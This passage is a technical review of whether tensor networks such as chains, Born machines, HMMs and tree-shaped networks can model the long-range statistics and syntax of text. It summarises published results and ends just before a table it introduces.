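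Measurements on words give similar results over much longer distances. In *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov (2023) represented each word of seven long books and their translations as a vector, so that words with similar uses had similar vectors. They averaged the similarity between words at each distance, up to 40,000 words in *Don Quixote*. For the English translation of that book, a power law had an average error of 20%, compared with 44% or 66% for an exponential, depending on the word vectors used. The power law also fitted better for every other text they compared except the French *Iliad*, where both fits were poor.

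The most precise recent exponents cover shorter distances. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) compared how often each pair of tokens occurs at a given distance with how often it would occur by chance. The largest singular value of the resulting matrix fell as distance to the power −0.88 in TinyStories, a collection of stories written by language models, and −0.94 in Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia exponent applies only up to about 32 tokens, after which the slope changes.

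These exponents affect how much text a model needs. In a sample of P tokens, pair frequencies fluctuate randomly by about 1/√P, so a model can detect dependence at distance n only if the dependence is larger than these fluctuations. With the TinyStories exponent, doubling the usable distance requires about 3.4 times as much text. Combined with a measure of how context reduces uncertainty, this relation predicts that a language model's excess loss falls as P^(−0.185) on TinyStories and P^(−0.141) on Wikipedia. Both predictions agreed well with the losses of transformers that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch.

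A balanced tree would reproduce the TinyStories exponent if each step kept about 74% of the correlation. But changing that percentage would change the exponent, so the match is not evidence for a tree. Lin and Tegmark also found rough power laws in human DNA and in a Bach partita, neither of which has a syntax tree.

A power law over a limited range does not rule out a chain either. Suppose an HMM has eight hidden switches with two positions each. The first switch's position stays correlated with its earlier position for about one word, the second's for four, the third's for 16, up to about 16,000 for the eighth. Each word reflects the position of one randomly picked switch, with faster switches picked more often. With suitable probabilities for picking each switch, the correlation between words roughly halves each time the distance between them quadruples, from one word to about 1,000. This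 is close to a power law with exponent −0.5, and the model has only 2⁸, or 256, hidden states.

Lin and Tegmark dismiss Markov models partly because one that conditions on the last 1,000 symbols would need an impossible number of parameters, about 10⁶⁰² even for an alphabet of four symbols. The example with switches avoids this problem by storing a few slowly changing facts instead of the exact symbols. It can match a text's two-point statistics without being a good model of the text.

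### From branching sentences to short paths

For sentences between a chain and a balanced tree, Gallego and Orús expect correlations between the two laws. They conclude that, on average, correlations in language fall as a power law. This requires more than frequent branching, because a tree can branch often and still be deep. The following table gives the average number of steps from the root to a word:

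| Words | Balanced tree | Random binary tree | Right-branching tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 55.0 | 500.5 |

The random column averages over all binary trees with equal probability. Their depth grows as the square root of the number of words, and the typical path between two words grows as the square root of the distance between them. With paths of this length, correlation falls with distance more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law.

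The average correlation, unlike the typical one, falls with distance as a power law with exponent −3/2, whatever fraction of the correlation each step keeps. In a few random trees, two distant words are only a few steps apart because a single long phrase lies between them, as when a relative clause separates a subject from its verb. The probability that a phrase has d words falls as d^(−3/2) in a very long random tree, and the average correlation falls at the same rate because these rare cases dominate it. This is steeper than the fall measured in text, where the exponents are −0.88 and −0.94.

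English syntax is mostly right-branching, which makes short paths even less likely. If a sentence has a right-branching spine with a three-word phrase attached at each step, the path between two words d apart has about d/3 steps, so the correlation falls exponentially at about a third of the rate in a plain chain. Averaging could still produce a power law if a fixed share of sentences of every length had nearly balanced trees, because correlations in those sentences would extend further than in the rest. That seems unlikely, since Gallego and Orús used an unusual word order to balance even eight words.

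A more basic obstacle is that a grammar that generates each sentence separately makes words in different sentences independent. In a text of twenty-word sentences, it predicts no dependence beyond a distance of 19 words. It is also hard to distinguish a power law from an exponential over such a short range. Syntax cannot explain the correlations in *Don Quixote* at distances of thousands of words, which must come from something that persists across sentences, such as topics, characters and style. Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov cite Manin, who attributed long-range correlations to slow changes in vocabulary within a text.

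One could extend the tree upwards by joining sentences into paragraphs and paragraphs into chapters. The path between distant words might then grow logarithmically with the distance between them, but not because of MERGE. The bonds above each sentence would also have to record what the sentence was about, but in the syntactic network they have the same label for every sentence.

### Dependence between blocks of text

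Two-point measurements also miss information that only appears when several words are taken together. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, therefore estimated how much the first part of a text tells about the rest. Counting is impossible for long blocks, because almost every block occurs only once. They used the probabilities q that a large language model assigns, in two ways:

- The direct estimate is the average of log q(Y | X) − log q(Y), where X is the first block and Y the second. It measures how much the model's prediction of Y improves when it can use X.
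- The second estimate, called vCLUB, compares the average of log q(Y | X) for blocks from the same text with its average when Y comes from a different text.

The direct method can be inaccurate at the start of Y because the model assumes that its input begins a text, whereas Y can begin in the middle of a sentence. To reduce the error, Chen and colleagues corrected the first two tokens using counts of token pairs. The second method avoids the problem because it always includes a first block.

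The texts came from Wikipedia and PG19, a collection of books published before 1919. The main model was LLaMA 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Both estimates grew as a power of text length L over thousands of tokens. For unequal splits, the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, and the direct method gave the larger values. LLaMA 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3 Base gave lower estimates for long texts, but the growth was still closer to a power law than to logarithmic.

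These exponents depend on how well the models use distant context. A model that misses a connection between X and Y underestimates their mutual information, and this error probably increases with length. Chen and colleagues therefore think the true exponents are higher. They also criticise the earlier estimate by Lu and colleagues. Adding symbols cannot reduce mutual information, but Lu and colleagues' method gave a lower value between a 50-symbol block and the next 150 symbols than between the same block and the next 50.

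The measurements by Cagnetta and colleagues give an independent check. They found that the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n^(−γ), where n is the number of previous tokens the model can use. Their values of γ were 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. If Hₙ is this uncertainty, the information between two blocks of ℓ tokens is

I(X; Y) = Σ (Hᵢ − Hᵢ₊ₗ), summed over i from 0 to ℓ − 1

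because the first block gives each token of the second block ℓ more tokens of context. This sum grows as ℓ^(1−γ), so the exponents would be about 0.68 and 0.74, within the range from *L²M*. The calculation extrapolates from contexts of a few tens of tokens, but it uses smaller models and a different kind of measurement.

Chen and colleagues also measured two-point mutual information and found that it fell as a power law with distance. They estimated it by counting token pairs directly, which gives too high a value when pairs are rare. To correct for this, they fitted a power law plus a constant and subtracted the constant. The remaining values lay on a straight line in a logarithmic plot, but because the correction assumes a power law, the line is weak evidence for a power law at long distances.

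### Why a balanced tree is too small

The information shared between blocks of text grows with their length, but a bond with D values carries at most log₂ D bits, so a chain with fixed D cannot represent texts of unlimited length. One of the fits in *L²M* puts this information at 2.01 × L^0.79 nats, where L is the length in tokens. For 1,000 tokens this is about 680 bits, so the bond between the blocks would need at least 2⁶⁸⁰ values, or about 10²⁰⁵.

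The balanced tree has the same problem, even though it gives the right form of two-point decay. Its two halves meet at the root, so a cut in the middle of the text crosses a single bond. With 30 categories, that bond carries at most 4.9 bits, however long the text is. Cuts elsewhere can cross up to one bond per level. For 1,024 words, that is at most ten bonds, or 49 bits, and doubling the length of the text raises that limit by only 4.9 bits.

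A PCFG with variable trees can carry more information. As the grammar generates a text from left to right, the words so far affect the rest only through the list of phrases that the grammar still has to complete. In a random binary tree over 1,000 words, this list has 27 or 28 phrases on average. With 30 categories, the list can hold about 135 bits, plus a few bits for its length. This limit grows as the square root of text length, which is slower than the growth reported in *L²M*, and the calculation treats the whole text as one tree instead of many short sentences.

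Chen and colleagues construct two families of Gaussian distributions in which the dependence between two distant numbers decays the same way but the information between blocks grows differently. Each family is built in layers, and each layer mixes numbers in groups of four. In the first family, three numbers in each group come from the layer below and one is new random noise. In the second, one comes from the layer below and three are new. The dependence between the most distant numbers follows the same power-law decay in both families. The information between two halves grows as a power of the length in the first family and as the logarithm of the length in the second.

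A tree can therefore have power-law growth if its bonds get larger towards the root. In a balanced tree over 1,000 tokens, the top bond would have to carry hundreds of bits about each half. This conflicts with coarse-graining as Gallego and Orús describe it, where a phrase of any length passes on only its category. Their tree can explain slow two-point decay, but only by leaving out most of the information that one part of a text gives about another.

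### Convolutional and recurrent networks

Gallego and Orús also used their account to predict that convolutional networks would suit language better than recurrent ones. A convolutional network combines neighbouring positions layer by layer, much like a tree, whereas a recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size, like a chain.

Lin and Tegmark's experiments already suggested that recurrent networks could do better than the analogy implies. They trained an LSTM on Wikipedia text. An LSTM is a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its state and what to forget. The mutual information in the text it generated fell roughly as a power law, with a slope similar to that of the original text, but it was too low at long distances. A Markov model based on pairs of characters had about 1,000 times as many parameters, but its text had less than a fifth of the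 LSTM's mutual information even at distances of about five characters. Lin and Tegmark suggest that the LSTM's layers forget at very different rates, like the eight switches above.

The fixed state is still a limitation. Chen and colleagues prove that the information a model can carry from one block to the next is at most proportional to the size of its stored state, plus the contribution of the current token. The state must therefore grow at least as fast as the information between blocks, which grows as L^β. They call this the L²M condition. A transformer meets it without growing its weights, because it stores vectors for every previous token. A recurrent network needs a larger model for longer texts to meet it. The size of the state corresponds to log D, not D, because a state of k bits can take 2ᵏ values.

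They tested this on PG19 by comparing GPT-2, a transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model with a fixed-size state. At about 130 million parameters each, the two models performed similarly near the start of a 4,096-token text, but GPT-2 did better later on. A GPT-2 with 355 million parameters was worse at first than a Mamba with 790 million but matched it towards the end.

These results are consistent with the condition, but the size limit alone cannot explain them. By the fit above, 4,096 tokens involve about 2,070 bits between blocks, and even a state of 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 16,000 bits. Mamba's difficulty at this length more likely comes from choosing, storing and retrieving the right information. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a model can meet it and still use long contexts poorly.

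The best evidence for the prediction in convolutional networks comes from artificial languages. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, generated sequences from random grammars whose trees all had the same balanced shape. No two hidden symbols could produce the same group of symbols, the property Gallego and Orús attribute to MERGE. The networks had to predict the last token from all the others.

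This task is much easier when the tree is known. In a 16-token sequence with two branches at each step, the last token depends on the rest through only five symbols: its neighbour, one phrase at each of three higher levels, and the root. A network without this information has to learn from combinations of 15 tokens. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) applies hierarchical n-gram models to language.

The convolutional networks, whose layers matched the tree exactly, learned faster than transformers. In one test, each hidden symbol had four possible expansions and the vocabulary had 16 tokens. The theory predicted that a transformer would need about 350,000 examples to find the third level of hidden symbols, and a convolutional network about 22,000. The measured losses of both types fell at the predicted rates.

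A further experiment by Cagnetta and colleagues showed that the convolutional networks' lasting advantage over transformers came mainly from weight sharing, not from their tree shape. Weight sharing lets a network apply a rule learned at one position everywhere else. The researchers trained networks with the same local connections but separate weights at each position. These networks learned the first levels about as fast as the convolutional networks, then slowed to the transformers' rate. In real text, phrases vary in length and position, so no fixed arrangement of layers can match every tree.

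Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) suggest that convolutional networks and state-space models might improve with more natural text at the same rate as transformers, but they did not test this. Transformers became the standard architecture for language, and the 2017 analogy does not describe them well. Attention connects any two positions in one step, so the path between words in a transformer does not grow with distance. A convolutional network shaped like a balanced tree passes information from one block to the next through at most one vector per level. As texts grew longer, it would fail the L²M condition, as a recurrent network does, unless its vectors also grew.

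## How well do chain-shaped networks model text?

The quality of a trained chain depends on its bond dimension and on whether training finds good values for its tensors. The main experiments up to 2024 used chains with fewer than 100 bond values, trained on artificial languages and small collections of text. In 2025, one group trained a hidden Markov model (HMM) with half a million bond values.

### Likelihood and normalisation

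Training a chain means adjusting its tensors to maximize the log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities of the training sequences. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty on new text and equals 2 to the power of the average number of bits per word, where a word with probability p contributes −log₂ p bits. A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among 100 equally likely words.

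Training a Born machine means raising f(s)², the chain's squared output for each training sequence s, relative to Zₙ, the sum of f² over all Vⁿ sequences of length n. Miller and colleagues use one tensor at every position and compute Zₙ by passing a D × D matrix Q along the chain. Q starts as ωωᵀ, and each position replaces it with

Σ A(w) Q A(w)ᵀ, summed over all words w

After n steps, Zₙ = αᵀQα. Suppose a chain outputs 1 for binary strings with an even number of ones and 0 for the others. Its bond has one value for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A(0) is the identity matrix, A(1) swaps the two values, and α = ω = (1, 0). The first step turns Q into the identity matrix and every later step doubles it, so Z₁₆ = 2¹⁵ = 32,768, the number of 16-digit binary strings with an even number of ones.

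With D = 50, each step takes VD³ multiplications, which is 3.4 million for an alphabet of 27 characters and 3.75 billion for a vocabulary of 30,000 words. The result applies to all training sequences of the same length, but it must be recomputed after every update.

The model that Pestun and colleagues proposed in 2017 needs no such calculation. If M is the product of the matrices for a phrase's words, the phrase has probability tr(P_L M P_R M*), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, M* is the conjugate transpose of M, and P_L and P_R are matrices that stand for the unknown text on either side. The model has two constraints, both summed over the vocabulary. The first, Σ Mᵢ P_R Mᵢ* = P_R, makes the probabilities of all phrases of a given length sum to 1. The second is Σ Mᵢ* P_L Mᵢ = P_L. They prove that word matrices satisfying the second constraint always have a matching P_R, so a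 training method could search among those matrices alone. They suggested methods from physics for this search but did not train a model.

### Gradient descent and sweeping

Gradient descent changes all the tensors at once, in small steps that increase the likelihood. Physicists more often optimise a chain by sweeping along it, in a method called the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG):

1. Contract two neighbouring tensors into one.
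2. Improve this merged tensor while holding the others fixed.
3. Split it again by singular value decomposition, discard the small singular values, and move along by one position.

The number of singular values kept in step 3 sets the bond dimension, so each bond can grow or shrink during training. Van der Poel and Zhao (2024), in *Entangling Machine Learning with Quantum Tensor Networks*, mention this advantage but note that the method requires a lot of computation. This is especially true for words, because the merged tensor has V²D² entries. With D = 50, it has 10,000 entries for binary digits and 250 billion for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Sweeping also assumes a separate tensor at each position, but changing one tensor in a uniform chain changes them all. The experiments below on uniform chains therefore use gradient descent or, for HMMs, a method that re-estimates probabilities.

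Long products of matrices make gradient descent unstable. If each matrix shrinks the running vector to 0.9 of its length, 500 words shrink it by a factor of about 10⁻²³. If each matrix stretches it by a factor of 1.1, it grows by a factor of 5 × 10²⁰. Rescaling the vector after every word and adding up the logarithms of the scaling factors keeps the numbers within range. But a long product also tends to turn all vectors toward the same direction, so the effect of early words disappears from both the output and the gradient. An ordinary recurrent network at least bounds its state by applying a function such as tanh at every step, but a chain has no such function.

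It helps to start each matrix near the identity, as van der Poel and Zhao do, so that information about early words initially passes along the chain almost unchanged. They also found that their chains learned worse when each update used a larger batch of sequences, and could not explain why. Large batches are a standard way to speed up training, so this could be a serious obstacle for bigger models.

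Because there is no nonlinear step and matrix multiplication is associative, a computer can multiply neighbouring pairs of matrices in parallel, then do the same with the results, and finish in about log₂ n rounds. This takes on the order of nD³ multiplications instead of nD². For 100 strings of length 500 and D = 50, Miller and colleagues measured 45 milliseconds per update on a graphics processor, compared with 50 for the sequential method. On an ordinary processor, the parallel method took three times as long.

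### Artificial languages and email addresses

Miller and colleagues trained uniform Born machines with D = 20 and D = 50 on artificial languages. They generated new strings, most of them longer than any in the training data, and counted how many were grammatical. The baselines were an HMM, a one-layer LSTM and a two-layer transformer, each with 20 or 50 hidden units.

The following table gives the percentage of grammatical strings. In the Tomita 5 language, a binary string must have an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. In Tomita 6, the difference between the two counts must be a multiple of three. The bracket language consists of balanced brackets with zeros anywhere among them.

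| Language and training strings | Length generated | Born machine | HMM | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 5, 10,000 | 30 | 99.9 | 49.8 | 52.8 | 50.5 |
| Tomita 6, 10,000 | 30 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 34.4 | 32.7 |
| Brackets, 1,000 | 50 | 32.5 | 12.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Brackets, 10,000 | 50 | 91.6 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

Half of all binary strings of length 30 satisfy the Tomita 5 rule, and about a third satisfy the Tomita 6 rule. The three baselines therefore learned neither rule, and the Born machine learned only the first. An HMM needs only four hidden states to represent Tomita 5, so it failed because of training, not capacity. Miller and colleagues were surprised that the Born machine learned so much more easily. They attribute the transformer's poor results to the small data sets.

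Their only real data were about 4,000 email addresses. A Born machine with D = 50 reached a perplexity of 7.8 per character, and 35% of the addresses it generated had a valid format. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards valid formats lowered the perplexity to 7.3 and raised the share of valid addresses to 37%. The chain can also sample exactly from the strings that match a chosen pattern. The test included no other model, so it does not show how chains compare with neural networks on real text.

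### Counting open brackets

For the bracket language, whose strings physicists call Motzkin chains, we can calculate the bond dimension a chain needs. At any cut, the text before it affects the text after it only through the number of brackets still open. In a string of length n, this number ranges from 0 to at most n/2, so an exact chain needs a bond dimension of n/2 + 1 in the middle, which is 9 for length 16 and 501 for length 1,000.

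van der Poel and Zhao trained Born machines on strings of length 16. Of the 43 million possible strings, 853,467 are valid, and the training set was a random quarter of these. With D = 8, the chains gave 99.3% of their probability to valid strings on average, but only 25% to the strings in the training set. They had therefore learned the rule instead of memorising examples.

The next table compares their results for each bond dimension with the number of strings a chain of that size could handle exactly. The middle column comes from counting the ways to have each number of brackets open after eight symbols.

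| D | Valid strings with fewer than D brackets open at the midpoint | Trained chain's probability on valid strings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.4% | 71% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 94% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99% |
| 7 | 99.99% | 14% |
| 8 | all but one string | 99% |

A chain with D = 4 could avoid invalid strings by never having more than three brackets open at once. But training on the likelihood gives an infinite penalty to a model that assigns zero probability to any training string, so the chain must spread some probability over strings with more open brackets, including invalid ones. The chain with D = 7 has enough capacity, but it failed because its training run was unstable.

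van der Poel and Zhao argue from theory that the bond dimension must grow in proportion to n, but they tested only one length. Exact representation does require linear growth. An approximation needs less, because the number of open brackets in a typical string grows only as √n. For length 1,000, roughly 45 bond values would cover 99% of strings at the midpoint, compared with 501 for all of them.

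The proposed factored core is meant to limit the growth by replacing each tensor of the chain with a vertical stack of smaller tensors. If each stack has h tensors and each horizontal bond has χ values, the combined bond between stacks has χʰ values. In theory, χ could then stay constant while h grows as log n. In the best version, every tensor in the stack has its own copy of the symbol index. With three layers and χ = 2, this version had a combined bond dimension of 8 and put 99.5% of the probability on valid strings. It used 1,920 parameters, compared with 2,736 for the plain chain.

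The factored core uses fewer parameters but does not necessarily reduce computation. In the experiments, van der Poel and Zhao first contracted each stack into an ordinary tensor. They estimate that separate contractions inside the stacks could require computation as low as the cube of log n. However, an exact calculation along the chain must still carry one number for each of the χʰ combined bond values, about n in total.

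### A chain with a softmax

To handle real vocabularies, *Language Modeling Using Tensor Trains* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaces normalisation by contraction with a softmax. Its Tensor Train Language Model (TTLM) updates a vector of R numbers by contracting it with a tensor and the current word, as in any chain. A final matrix and the softmax then turn the vector into next-word probabilities, as in a transformer. For R = 20 and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, this output step takes 600,000 multiplications per predicted word, whereas one step of the Born machine's normalisation takes 240 million.

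After this change, the network represents the scores before the softmax, not the probability tensor. It therefore loses a useful property of chains, because contracting it no longer gives exact sums of probabilities over missing words.

They tested the model on the Penn Treebank, with 929,000 training words, and on WikiText-2, with about 2.1 million words from Wikipedia. In two variants, TTLM-Tiny and TTLM-Large, smaller tensors make up the chain's main tensor, and the input and output layers share parameters. These are the test perplexities with R = 20 or 20 hidden units:

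| Model | WikiText-2 | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TTLM | 546.4 | 559.8 |
| TTLM-Tiny | 94.9 | 106.8 |
| TTLM-Large | 82.3 | 99.3 |
| Simple recurrent network | 96.6 | 115.3 |
| Transformer | 293.0 | 208.7 |

The plain chain's perplexity is more than five times that of TTLM-Large. Yet both variants are special cases of the plain chain, since one can contract their smaller tensors into a single tensor of the same size and their output layers into a single matrix. The plain chain could therefore represent the same predictions with the same bond dimension, so its poor score must come from training or overfitting.

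The advantage over the simple recurrent network is limited to small models. The recurrent network kept improving up to 40 hidden units, while TTLM-Large got worse on the test set from R = 25 onward because it overfitted. Su and colleagues expect their models to do better only between about 5 and 40 units. The transformer's score is weak evidence about transformers in general, because this one had a single layer and 20 hidden units.

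### How much of the bond a classifier uses

In *Explainable Natural Language Processing with Matrix Product States* (2022), Tangpanitanon, Mangkang and colleagues measured how much of a trained chain's bond space carries information. Their chain reads 50 words of a film review and predicts whether the review is positive. At each step, it computes one vector from the previous state and another from the current word, then multiplies them entry by entry. They found that adding adjustable constants to both vectors was crucial for training, which amounts to giving the chain one more bond value.

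The measure was the entanglement entropy at the middle of the chain, which is at most log₂ D bits for bond dimension D. With fixed word vectors of four numbers each, the entropy rose until about D = 20 and then levelled off at 2.53 bits, equivalent to about six equally weighted bond values. The maximum for D = 20 is 4.32 bits. Test accuracy levelled off at the same point, at 86.3%, so the entropy plateau marked the size beyond which a larger bond no longer helped. Longer word vectors allowed more entropy, up to 5.09 bits for vectors of 32 numbers.

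Training the word vectors together with the chain gave lower entropy and higher accuracy. The entropy peaked at 1.17 bits near D = 5 and fell to about 0.94 bits at D = 20, while test accuracy rose from 90% to 90.5%. The vectors for opposite words such as "boring" and "interesting" differed more as D rose to about 5, and changed little after that. Tangpanitanon and colleagues conclude that the model relied more on the meanings of individual words than on information carried along the chain.

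This conclusion applies to sentiment analysis, where a few strong words often settle a yes-or-no question. A language model has to predict every word, so its bonds must carry far more information. The entropy also describes the chain's coefficients for all combinations of word-vector coordinates, including many that never occur in reviews, so it does not directly measure how much information the chain stores about real text.

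### Chains since 2025

The strongest recent results come from non-negative chains. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) trained HMMs with up to 2¹⁹ (524,288) hidden states. An ordinary transition matrix for that many states would be too large, so they arranged the states in a grid and split each transition into two stages. The first stage changes the row, with probabilities that depend on the column, and the second changes the column, with probabilities that depend on the new row. For 2¹⁸ states, this reduces the multiplications per step from 69 billion to 268 million.

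They trained these models by expectation-maximisation. This method estimates how probable each hidden state is at each position in the text, then uses those estimates to recompute the transition and emission probabilities, which always remain valid probabilities. Starting training from a combination of smaller trained HMMs gave better results than starting from random values.

On text8, a collection of Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and spaces, the largest model needed 1.57 bits per character, compared with 1.69 for an ordinary HMM with 2¹⁵ states and at most 1.47 for the best diffusion model in the comparison, which generates text by repeatedly revising a whole sequence. The gap is much wider on the One Billion Word data set with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, where the large HMM had a perplexity of 190, compared with 321 for the ordinary HMM and at most 40 for the best diffusion model.

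Some recent work uses chains to classify sequences rather than generate text. In *Sequence Processing with Quantum Tensor Networks*, Harvey, Yeung and Meichanetzidis (2023) built complex-valued networks from quantum circuits and ran them on a quantum processor. The networks sorted language and biological sequences into two classes, so the results include no perplexity to compare with a language model's. In a direct comparison on TinyStories, *What's in a Tree?* found that chain models did worse than its tree-shaped models, which did worse than deep transformers.

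Scores on WikiText-2 give a rough idea of how far chains trail transformers. *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (2026) reports a perplexity of 4.98 per token for a compressed version of Llama-2-13B, a transformer released in 2023. If a word has about 1.4 tokens, that is roughly 9.5 per word, compared with 82.3 for TTLM-Large. Llama also had far more parameters and training text. Scale matters for recurrent models too. *M²RNN* (2026) reports a WikiText perplexity of 33.7 for a simple recurrent network with 410 million parameters, and 22.9 for the state-space model Mamba-2 at the same size. No one appears to have trained a chain under comparable conditions.

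More hidden states alone are unlikely to close the gap. In one series of experiments by Zhang and colleagues, doubling the number of states from 2¹² to 2¹³ improved the result by 0.13 bits per character, but doubling it from 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ improved it by only 0.09. Each doubling also raises the bond's capacity by only one bit, so even with 2¹⁹ states it can carry at most 19 bits. If the growth law that Chen and colleagues fitted to longer texts also holds for 128 tokens, the length of the One Billion Word sequences, the two halves of such a text share about 130 bits of information.

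## Do tree-shaped networks trained on text find its syntax?

A tree tensor network combines words into larger and larger units, but these units need not be phrases. If the first tensor always joins the first two words, it correctly groups "the dog" in "the dog barks" but wrongly groups "dogs chase" in "dogs chase the cat". To find syntax, training would have to find a suitable tree for each sentence, and these trees would have to match a linguist's more closely than simple guesses do.

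### A tree-shaped Born machine

Pestun and Vlassopoulos (2017) proposed a tree-shaped Born machine in *Tensor Network Language Model*. They argued that chains cannot reproduce the power-law correlations of text. From the root down, each tensor in their network turns one bond into two until the branches reach the words.

Every tensor in the model is an isometry, so the whole network preserves length and the probabilities sum to 1 whatever values the tensors have. Training by gradient descent therefore does not require calculating the total separately, as it did for the Born machines that Miller and colleagues trained. With 30 values per bond, an inner tensor has 27,000 complex entries. Subtracting the isometry conditions and the gauge freedom leaves 26,100 complex numbers to learn.

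Pestun and Vlassopoulos expected the upper levels to represent meaning. For instance, "large hill" and "small mountain" would become nearly the same vector a few levels up, because the choice between them makes little difference to the rest of the text. They also suggested translating between two languages by connecting the upper levels of their networks.

They recognised that the bonds near the root would have to grow to reproduce the correlations in text. They considered a MERA-like network as an alternative, which might keep the bonds smaller but takes more computation to contract. They fixed the network's shape in advance for simplicity, and hoped a later version would sum over many shapes. They describe the construction as theoretical and trained no model.

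### Rewiring a tree by mutual information

Harada, Okubo and Kawashima (2024) developed a way to learn the shape from data, which they call the adaptive tensor tree. It is also a Born machine, and it starts from any tree whose tensors have three indices each. Training repeats these steps:

1. Contract two neighbouring tensors into one tensor with four indices, and adjust it to fit the data better.
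2. Split it again in each of the three possible ways. If the indices lead to parts A, B, C and D of the data, these are AB–CD, AC–BD and AD–BC.
3. Adjust the new tensors for each split, and estimate the mutual information between the two sides of the new bond.
4. Keep the split with the least mutual information, and move to a neighbouring bond.

Suppose A, B, C and D are fair coin flips, with A always equal to C and B always equal to D. Pairing A with B or D means the bond between the two pairs must carry 2 bits. It carries none if A is paired with C, so the method keeps that split. Placing related variables close together therefore makes the best use of small bonds.

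One test used ten random patterns of 128 bits, in which the middle 64 bits were always zero. Only the two ends carried information, so a chain had to pass that information across the middle. The chain's loss stayed above the theoretical minimum of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, but the adaptive tree reached that minimum and moved the two ends together.

The method also recovered relations that Harada and colleagues had built into artificial data. In one case, a variable depended on whether two others differed, a relation that can't be detected from any two of the variables alone. They also applied the method to the daily movements of 436 stocks in the S&P 500, recording only whether each did better than average. Companies in the same sector tended to form subtrees, although the method had no information about sectors. Utilities formed their own subtree from every starting point, but the arrangement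 of the sectors relative to one another changed between runs.

None of the data was text, and the method would not find syntax without a major change, because it learns one tree for the whole data set. A company stays in the same sector every day, but the third word of a sentence can be a verb in one sentence and a noun in the next. In the invented language whose sentences have the pattern x x y y or x y y x, the bond must carry 7.6 bits if the tree splits the first two words from the last two, or the middle two from the outer two. The method would correctly reject the remaining split, which requires 12.3 bits, but either of the other two gives the wrong tree for half the sentences.

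### Tree-grams

The largest test of trees on text comes from *What's in a Tree?*, whose models are called tree-grams. A tree-gram predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, where n is the horizon. It represents every token, and every group of tokens, by a vector of d numbers, where d is the rank. Two kinds of merge build each layer from the one below:

- A two-way merge multiplies one vector z by a matrix, giving Wz.
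- A three-way merge multiplies two neighbouring vectors entry by entry and then applies a matrix, giving W(z₁ ⊙ z₂).

The names count the tensor's indices, including its output. A general three-way tensor with d = 1,024 would have about 1.07 billion entries, but this form needs only 1.05 million. After reaching the top of the tree, the calculation goes back down to the missing token's position, where a softmax gives the next-token probabilities.

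The main experiments used 529 million tokens of TinyStories and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. For each horizon n, the researchers used large neural models of different types to estimate the n-gram entropy, which is the lowest achievable loss. These models all converged to about the same value. Tree-grams with d = 1,024 matched this estimate up to about n = 8. At longer horizons they still improved but fell behind deep transformers.

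Comparisons with transformers of the same size, context length and number of training steps gave similar results. Tree-grams did better than shallow transformers at short horizons, but deep transformers did better at long ones. At n = 32, the tree-gram's loss kept falling as d rose from 64 to 1,024, while the shallow transformers' loss levelled off. The remaining gap may therefore come partly from limited rank, and the researchers also suspect their training method is not the best for tree-grams.

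### Seven shapes and a router

Each layer of a tree-gram has about half as many vectors as the one below. For n = 32, the layers have 32, 17, 9, 5, 3 and 2 vectors. The first layer therefore needs 15 three-way merges and two two-way merges, which can occur in 136 orders. The later layers allow 9, 5, 3 and 2 orders, so there are 136 × 9 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 36,720 shapes.

The researchers trained seven of these shapes separately, with the two-way merges at the left, in the middle or at the right. After tuning, all seven reached nearly the same loss and differed only in predicting the last few tokens of the window. The researchers called one group "aligned" because of the hypothesis, which they did not test, that English is mainly right-branching. A shape from this group had a higher loss (1.847 nats) than one from the opposite group (1.805 nats).

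The 36,720 shapes are much alike, so this result does not show that the shape of a tree is irrelevant to prediction. All of them have five layers, whereas a right-branching tree over 31 words has 30. The experiment covers only nearly balanced trees, a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ binary trees possible for the 31 words of context.

A tree-gram's shape is also fixed relative to the token being predicted, so each earlier word moves one place in the tree when the prediction advances by one token. The tree can combine "his" and "guitar" in the first layer at one step but only in a higher layer at the next, so it cannot consistently represent "his guitar" as a phrase.

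A further experiment let the model select a shape for each sequence. At every layer, a router scored the possible groupings using a linear function of the vectors, and the model used the best one or two. The 100 most probable shapes received 70% to 91% of the total probability, depending on the router and the random seed. Removing about 95% of the available merges at each level barely changed the predictions.

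The preferred shapes depended on the random seed. Two training runs with the same type of router shared none of their 100 most probable shapes. Among their top 500, they shared three when the model used one grouping per layer and none when it used two, although chance alone would produce about seven. If the router had discovered a property of English, different runs should have found some of the same shapes. The researchers draw no linguistic conclusion from the preferences and say the router's starting values or training could explain them.

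They also found that in one network shape, different layers kept information about separate stretches of the earlier text. An untrained network with the same shape did too, so the wiring can produce this division without training.

### What makes tree-grams only partly tensor networks

The merges alone would form a tensor network, but tree-grams add three standard transformer parts around them. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a nonlinear step, processes each merged vector. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors, and residual connections add each merge's input to its output.

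As in the chain of Su and colleagues, the softmax prevents exact sums over missing words, and d is not the bond dimension of the probability tensor. With MLPs, even the scores before the softmax can have a rank above d.

These are the validation losses in nats per token for n = 32 and d = 1,024, with the other parameters adjusted to keep the model size the same:

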